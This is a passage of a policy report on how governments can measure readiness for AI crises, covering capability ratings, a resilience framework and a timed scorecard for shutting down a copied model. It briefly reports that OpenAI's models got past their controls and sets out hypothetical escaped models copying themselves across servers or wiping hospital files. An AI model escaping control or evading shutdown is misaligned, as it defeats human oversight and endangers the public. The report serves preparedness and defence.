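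- Externalities: a scale for the harm that using the capability does, from low, where it costs only money and effort, to severe, where the harm lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

Separate scales for benefit and harm keep a powerful but damaging measure from looking merely average.

Timing affects all of these judgements. The rater divides the crisis into stages and finds the earliest one at which there is a need, a well-meaning government would know of the need and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. The rater judges effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that stage, but may judge deployability at a later one, as long as the delay wouldn't make the measure less effective or more harmful. This gives an unprepared government as much time as possible, so a rating of "not deployable" is a fairly strong judgement.

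The first decision rule picks out capabilities that a government is unlikely to regret having:

no-regret = applicable AND effectiveness at least partial AND externalities at most significant

Another rule identifies capabilities that a response cannot do without:

indispensable = applicable AND necessary AND effectiveness at least partial

Neither rule considers whether the government could improvise. A capability is worth holding as insurance if a government would need it and could not put it together in time, whatever harm its use might do. A simple version of that rule would be:

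insurance = indispensable AND NOT deployable

The power to cut a model off from its servers shows how the rules can diverge. These crises and ratings are invented:

| Crisis | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied model runs at one server company | Yes | No | Yes | Major | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Copies run at many companies that also host hospital systems | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | Severe | No | Yes |
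| Criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers | Yes | No | No | Negligible | Significant | No | No |
| Elected leaders use AI to stay in office | No | | | | | No | No |

The shutdown power passes the no-regret rule in one crisis out of four and the insurance rule in two. The crisis on which the rules disagree is the worse of the first two, so a minister who built only no-regret capabilities might be unable to act when the copies reached the hospitals' servers. A named lead agency would help at least partly in each of the first three crises and do almost no harm, so it would easily outscore the shutdown power under the no-regret rule.

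### What the pilot found

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. Twelve of them, including the means to verify what a developer is doing and to contain a model, had to be prepared in advance. The gap between the capabilities a crisis called for and those a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 percent) and concentration of power (57 percent). It was 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats, where existing institutions can help.

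This is plausible. Britain's benefits ministry could call on experienced cyber investigators during the November 2026 attack, but no country has a comparable service for escaped models. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes that governments must develop the tools to handle an AI crisis long before one happens.

Some loss-of-control crises required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". Even a complete set would be fragile. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work at the same time only 28 percent of the time (0.9^12).

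That inference is probably too strong. A capability counts as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so one essential measure can make every capability it relies on count as necessary too. Real responses also have more alternatives to government action. Hugging Face dealt with the July 2026 break-in without waiting for a government, and a cooperative server company could do the same in the hypothetical crisis.

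At the other extreme, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". That scenario belongs to the concentration-of-power class, in which a government may be part of the problem.

Coordination ranked first under most of the decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both steps cost little. They point out that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and that it would have been better to have them beforehand.

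Nine of the 13 capabilities were worth having for global catastrophes that don't threaten humanity's existence. The other four, all forms of containment, were needed only in existential scenarios. That result probably depends on which scenarios were in the library. Officials would also need to contain a model copied onto several thousand rented chips, which is far from an existential threat, so even a minister who thinks existential scenarios are far-fetched has reason to prepare for containment.

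### How much two ratings can support

No capability in the pilot received more than two ratings for the same crisis. Two people can agree often without having learned anything. Suppose two raters each answer "no" to the question about deployability 90 percent of the time, at random. They will both say "no" in 81 percent of cases and both say "yes" in 1 percent, so they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

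kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters actually agreed in 90 percent of cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate. When they disagree, two ratings are not enough to tell which rater is unusual.

More raters from the same team would help only a little. The raters also wrote the scenarios and had worked together in a summer programme, so they probably shared assumptions about what governments can do. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the ratings are informed guesses where a state has never acted, and that experts' time limits any expansion. Rating all 65 capabilities across the 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 combinations and up to 9,100 judgements from each rater. Language models could do some of this work, but only after researchers had compared their ratings with those of experts.

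Coordination's first place deserves particular caution because Mengesha, who designed the later study, had already argued for more attention to it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argued that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response. Four colleagues did the ratings, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it, since they knew the method and probably Mengesha's views.

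The no-regret rule also favours coordination, because it favours capabilities that help a little in many crises and do little harm, as a phone list and a lead agency do. This is partly why coordination would probably have done well with different raters too. The recommendation is still sensible, because naming a lead agency is easy and the September and November 2026 incidents both showed unclear responsibilities. But it is weak evidence that coordination matters more than the power to issue a shutdown order.

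Counting every scenario equally also favors the types of crisis that appear most often in the library. If the library had twice as many cyber crises, capabilities for handling them would rise in the ranking, just as they would if Mengesha and colleagues had rated such crises more likely. They accept this and prefer it to weights that would require predictions. Their preference is defensible as long as the library stays public, because anyone who disagrees can add scenarios and see whether the ranking changes.

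### What the method leaves out

The ratings describe what a crisis demands from a generically competent government, not what any particular government has, so Britain and Burundi would get the same list. For Britain, Mengesha and colleagues suggest doing the work through the existing National Capabilities Assessment, though no institution is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the country needs across departments.

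The method also does not include costs. Davis treats the budget as part of planning and asks how much of a capability is enough. The Pentagon, for example, decided that the ability to drop one brigade by parachute was enough, because it found few uses for a larger drop, which would also have been expensive. An AI minister has to make the same kind of decision about technical staff. The ratings might show that a government needs people who can examine a model, but not whether it needs 20 or 200.

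The ratings also don't specify when to act. A government may decide that it needs a secure computing centre for studying a captured model but wait to build it until models reach a certain level of capability. It would have to choose that level separately.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues start from the country instead of the crisis. They point out that the harm a model does depends on the country as well as the model's capabilities. A hacking tool, for example, is much more dangerous in a country with badly protected hospitals. Their framework sorts statistics into three categories. Vulnerability covers conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poverty or dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity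 covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Coping capacity is closest to readiness, but it overlaps with vulnerability. A shortage of hospital beds counts as vulnerability, for example, although beds also help a country cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, the harm that would occur if nobody responded, but decided it would be too hard to measure.

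They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. Some of the results were:

| Category | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with at least ten employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | Developers on GitHub, as a stand-in for security professionals | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
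| Coping capacity | Surveyed Queensland hospitals that had trained for chemical or biological attacks within a year | 2 of 6 | None |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met cybersecurity requirements in 2024 | 15% | None |
| Adaptive capacity | Global Cybersecurity Index | Top tier | Other countries in lower tiers |

The last two rows show why the choice of indicator matters. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity in the same year that only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met the required practices. The 15 percent figure is more useful to a minister because it describes what agencies were doing and can be measured again the next year.

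Several other indicators are weak. Most GitHub developers are not security specialists. The high share of businesses reporting cyber incidents may mean that Australian firms are easier to attack or better at noticing attacks. The table's entry on plans for chemical and biological emergencies is a grade of B minus from Claude.

Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough, because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor the same data for other countries. Many of the figures were international rankings. The Global Health Security Index supplied much of the biological data, so its disputed record during COVID-19 also weakens the trial.

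They still identified four areas for improvement: health stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, government cybersecurity, and the cyber workforce. These are reasonable priorities, and a government could pursue all of them without any AI crisis in mind.

The trial left out loss of control because, in 2025, Gandhi and colleagues thought it was too poorly defined to assess. They expected to add it as research on emergency responses matured. The omission now looks more serious because OpenAI's models got past their controls at least twice in the following year.

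*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, applying 16 indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered matters that also help to sell products, such as verifying an agent's identity, more than emergency shutdown obligations, incident disclosure or repairing harm to people. Microsoft may have safeguards that the documents don't mention. Simons and colleagues recommend testing whether independent raters agree and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does, the company version has the same problem as the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues.

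### One minister, two reports

Suppose an Australian minister had both assessments and money for only a few projects. The framework would show that most Australian government bodies had failed to meet basic cybersecurity requirements. That problem has a clear remedy, and the minister could track progress by the share of bodies that meet the requirements. The capability ratings would show that responding to an escaped model takes a lead institution and a way to contain the model, and that a government cannot improvise most of what it needs, but these findings would apply equally to Canada.

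The two reports would therefore support different spending. The framework supports spending on hospitals, stockpiles and training, which take years and are useful in many emergencies. The ratings support first making arrangements that officials could complete within weeks, then building specialised capabilities that may never be used. Naming the lead institution would be the better first step for the minister, because it costs almost nothing and leaves the cybersecurity budget intact.

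The minister's most urgent question is whether Australia could shut down the copied model this weekend, and the minister could not learn that from either report. The framework has no indicator for it, and the ratings assume a hypothetical government. To find out, officials would have to check whether their own agencies have each of the capabilities listed as indispensable.

Broader country assessments do not fill this gap either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026 and found them relatively strong at setting standards and joining international bodies, but weaker at controlling deployment and at reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers actual governments and is useful for finding weak areas, but a country's rating for deployment control does not establish that a particular official can disconnect a particular customer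 outside office hours.

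## A trial scorecard for government readiness

The Australian minister could not learn from either proposal whether the country could shut down a copied model this weekend. A scorecard based on the five requirements would give a better indication, because officials can time how long they take to meet each one. The five cases also suggest what usually goes wrong.

### Money, law, information and owners

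Lack of money was the main problem only at the American testing centre, which has $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money but no legal right to demand a model. Pentagon officials had the money and authority to buy, but left the most contentious clause until after signing.

The US government lacks information about domestic computing clusters, mainly because the law doesn't generally require owners to report them. Emergency powers are also limited mainly by law. The US has no statute for stopping a model, and the British statute sets tests that are hard to meet early in a crisis.

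Incident response suffers from unclear ownership as well as high reporting thresholds. Every serious risk in Britain's national assessment officially has a lead department, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). But a parliamentary committee that examined the National Security Strategy reported "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for what.

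More money would therefore help less than one might expect, and most of the gaps need a new law or a decision by a senior official. Five cases are too few to show how common each cause is, especially since some of the cases became well known only because something went wrong.

The requirements also depend on one another. Officials cannot ask a judge to stop a computation until they know where it is running and what it is doing, so emergency powers are of little use without compute visibility and technical staff. The staff need legal access to unreleased models, and fast procurement to bring in outside specialists when necessary.

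Testing each requirement separately can therefore make a government look more prepared than it is. In a mock hearing on a shutdown order, the lawyers start with a complete file of evidence, which officials might need two days to assemble in a real crisis. A government could pass all five tests and still fail if it needed all five abilities in one weekend.

### One measure for each requirement

We made the scorecard below for this report, and no government uses it. For each requirement, it lists the measure that seems closest to readiness and hardest to fake.

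| Requirement | Measure | Unit | Evidence accepted | How a government could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Time from the completion of a frontier model to a government test that meets a minimum standard | Days | Record: the developer's log and the test report | Run a shallow test on an early version; leave out models that companies use only internally |
| Procurement speed | Time from an official's request until a supplier's people or software start work | Days | Unannounced drill: small test orders | Order only from a company that expects the call; choose easy purchases |
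| Compute visibility | Time to name the person who controls a randomly chosen cluster | Hours | Unannounced drill | Choose famous sites; accept a shell company as the answer |
| Incident response | Time from the start of an incident to a decision by its named owner | Hours | Unannounced drill; computer records of real incidents | Start the clock at discovery; leave out missing times |
| Emergency powers | Time from a request to a signed order that survives a mock hearing | Hours | Document: a draft order for each kind of case. Unannounced drill: the hearing | Choose easy cases or weak opposing lawyers |

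The scorecard accepts documents as evidence only for emergency powers, and only together with a drill, because a document records what a government intends. For example, Britain aimed to secure all government organisations against known cyber weaknesses by 2030, but the government admitted in 2026 that it could not meet the target (Martin 2026, *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*).

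Before anyone can compare days with hours, someone has to set a time limit for each row, such as 12 hours for naming a cluster's user. The score is then a percentage:

score = 100 × trials that succeed within the limit / all trials

When a scorecard reports how often staff met a time target, the denominator has to include the trials in which they never completed the task. Between January and June 2026, actors pretending to have bird flu walked into emergency departments and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff gave the patient a mask and an isolation room in 44 of 73 drills, or 60 percent. When staff isolated the patient, they took a median of 11 minutes, against a target of 10, and met the target 48 percent of the time. If the 21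 drills in which they never isolated the patient are counted as failures, they met the target 34 percent of the time.

Even unannounced drills can make participants look better prepared than they are. The facilities in these drills had volunteered, their coordinators received a one-page handout on bird flu beforehand, and some staff may have found out about the drill. The true rate for the region was probably lower.

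### Why averages mislead

Suppose government A scores 90 on four requirements and 10 on compute visibility, while government B scores 60 on all five. One way to combine each government's scores is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root.

| Way of combining the scores | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 58 | 60 |
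| Minimum | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that all five work, if they fail independently | 6.6% | 7.8% |

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if each crisis calls for only one of the five requirements and all are needed equally often. Government A would then cope with 74 percent of crises and Government B with 60 percent. The mean also makes sense when strength in one area can fully make up for weakness in another.

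If every crisis calls for all five, and failing at one does not make failing at another more likely, the chance of success is the product of the five scores. The geometric mean ranks governments in the same order as this product, so it is a fair basis for a ranking. But a reader could mistake A's 58 for a 58 percent chance of coping, when the chance under these assumptions is 6.6 percent.

The minimum score is the right summary if an opponent can choose where to strike. A thief who knew that A could rarely identify a cluster's users would run the stolen model on one. A government's chance of success in any crisis that needs all five abilities also can't exceed its minimum score, which is 10 percent for A. B could succeed up to 60 percent of the time, but only if all five abilities failed in the same crises.

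Evidence from disease outbreaks suggests that B would do much worse than that. Thailand uses a target called 7-1-7, under which officials should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify health authorities within one more day and complete the first response within another seven. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,435 events, in which officials met the three parts 85, 73 and 83 percent of the time and met all three in 50 percent of events. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes that the parts fail independently, gives about 52 percent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83). That is close to the actual result, while the arithmetic mean of 80 percent is far too high.

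Median times can mislead in the same way. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, an earlier study of five countries, found median times of six days for detection and zero for notification, both within the target, and eight days for response, one day over. Yet only 27 percent of events met all three parts of the target.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows how an average can hide weaknesses behind strengths. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and the second's is 6.

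The geometric mean only reduces the problem. Government A could overtake B by raising its four good scores from 90 to 94, even if its compute visibility score stayed at 10. The OECD advises that neither kind of average is suitable if no gain in one area can make up for a loss in another.

The choice of rule also affects what ministers try to improve. In a worked example in JRC's *Step 6*, a set of training slides, a country scores 10, 8.6 and 1.4. Raising the lowest score by one point increases the geometric mean by about 20 percent, while raising the 8.6 by one point increases it by about 4 percent. The arithmetic mean rises by about 5 percent either way. Ministers who wanted a better geometric mean would therefore start with their lowest score. The OECD notes that countries with low scores prefer the arithmetic mean, which is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone knows the scores.

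Rankings that don't use averages also depend on the choice of decision rule. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions ranked at or near the top under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing deployed AI systems ranked first with 32 percent.

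A government should therefore publish the five scores without a total. If ministers want a single number, the best one is the share of full rehearsals in which officials completed the whole response in time.

### Hours needed and hours available

It makes more sense to add hours than scores, because a crisis continues while officials work through the response chain. The total shows whether they would be in time, although they still need the separate figures to find the slowest step. These times are invented for the crisis with the rented servers:

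| Step | Hours | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the copied model | 14 | Compute visibility |
| Reach the named owner | 2 | Incident response |
| Bring in outside specialists | 8 | Procurement speed |
| Work out what the model is doing | 16 | Technical staff |
| Issue a valid order | 12 | Emergency powers |
| Disconnect the servers | 3 | Incident response |
| Total | 55 | |

The government is ready for only one of these three crises. If the model stays with one server company for five days, the government has 65 hours to spare. If the model copies itself to a second company after 36 hours, officials disconnect the servers 19 hours too late. If it wipes a hospital's files within six hours, it does the damage before anyone in government notices.

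Some steps can overlap. If lawyers prepared the order while the specialists were still examining the model, the total would fall to 43 hours. Agreeing terms with the specialists beforehand could save another eight, leaving 35, one hour less than the model needs to spread. If 35 hours is only the median, the response would be fast enough little more than half the time. Overlapping steps would not help with the attack on the hospital, which would have to be prevented or stopped by an automatic shutdown.

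Hospital drills show how much the scenario can matter. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) reported in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* that staff in New York City emergency departments masked and isolated the patient in 78 percent of 95 drills in 2016. In the 2026 drills, staff did so only 55 percent of the time. The hospitals had not necessarily become worse, because the scenarios differed. The 2016 actors had symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, while the 2026 actors had not travelled but had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Kyaw and colleagues found that staff asked about travel in 80 percent of drills, but about sick animals on arrival in only seven of the 73.

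Every score should come with its scenario and time limit. A government that scores 90 in drills where the model stays on one company's servers might score 20 in drills where it moves off them.

### Checking the scores against small incidents

Officials can test the scorecard by giving an auditor their predictions before a drill or incident. Suppose they predict that they will name a cluster's user within 12 hours in 90 percent of cases. If they succeed in 17 of the next 20 drills, the prediction is still plausible. If they succeed in only 12, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a team with a true success rate of 90 percent would do that badly less than once in 1,000 sets of 20 drills.

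Twenty drills are not enough to measure the success rate precisely. A result of 12 out of 20 fits any true rate from about 36 to 81 percent. A rise from 55 to 60 percent between two years, or a small gap between two countries, would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

Governments already make predictions during incidents, but often ones that nobody can check. After the November cyberattack, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions promised in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) to restore its online services "as quickly as possible", which no outcome could contradict. A prediction that universal credit would be back within five days would have been wrong by a day, and officials could have learned from the error.

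A team could make its predictions look accurate by forecasting failure and then failing. The success rate should therefore appear beside the prediction.

Cyber incidents may soon provide plenty of cases. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. These attacks will test incident response and sometimes technical staff. They will rarely require a shutdown order or a search for a hidden cluster, so officials will have to rely on drills to test compute visibility and emergency powers.

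Results from small incidents may not carry over to serious ones. Watakulsin and colleagues found that Thai officials responded on time to 83 percent of all events but to 99 percent of those involving the most dangerous diseases. Officials detected 85 percent of all events on time, but 71 percent of those involving the dangerous diseases. Judging officials by ordinary outbreaks would therefore have underestimated their response to serious diseases and overestimated their detection of them. Thai law requires officials to investigate the dangerous diseases within 12 hours, which may explain the faster response. It's unclear whether minor AI incidents would make a government look more or less prepared for serious ones than it is, so the scorecard should list the two separately.

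### Scores as targets and as secrets

Publishing a score gives officials a reason to raise it, which is useful only if they do so by becoming more capable. With a 12-hour limit, they might drop a difficult case once the limit had passed, because finishing it in 13 hours or in three days would count equally as a failure. Auditors should therefore record how many hours each case took as well as the percentage. Officials could also practise for a scenario they expected. In Britain, independent panels could choose the scenarios instead. The Cabinet Office tried out such panels in December 2025 to scrutinise preparedness for the most serious crises.

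Publication could also help attackers. Mengesha and colleagues defend publishing their own list of capabilities by arguing that it describes what governments do, not how to attack them, and that an opponent could infer the gaps anyway. That argument is convincing for a general list but less so for measured times. An attacker who learned that a government needs 14 hours to notice a copied model would know how long the model could run undisturbed.

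The risk of publishing scores differs by requirement. Foreign spies would gain little from knowing how long the government takes to buy software, and the laws on emergency powers are already public, so governments can publish those two scores in full. The same is mostly true of the time taken to test models. Compute visibility and incident response are more sensitive, so governments could publish those results in broad bands after a six-month delay.

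Britain's Cabinet Office keeps its full assessment of national risks secret and publishes a less detailed version as the National Risk Register. The same approach could work for the two sensitive scores, with cleared legislators seeing the exact hours and the public learning whether the result had improved. An outside auditor should confirm the public version, because a government that kept the details to itself could claim progress every year without making any.
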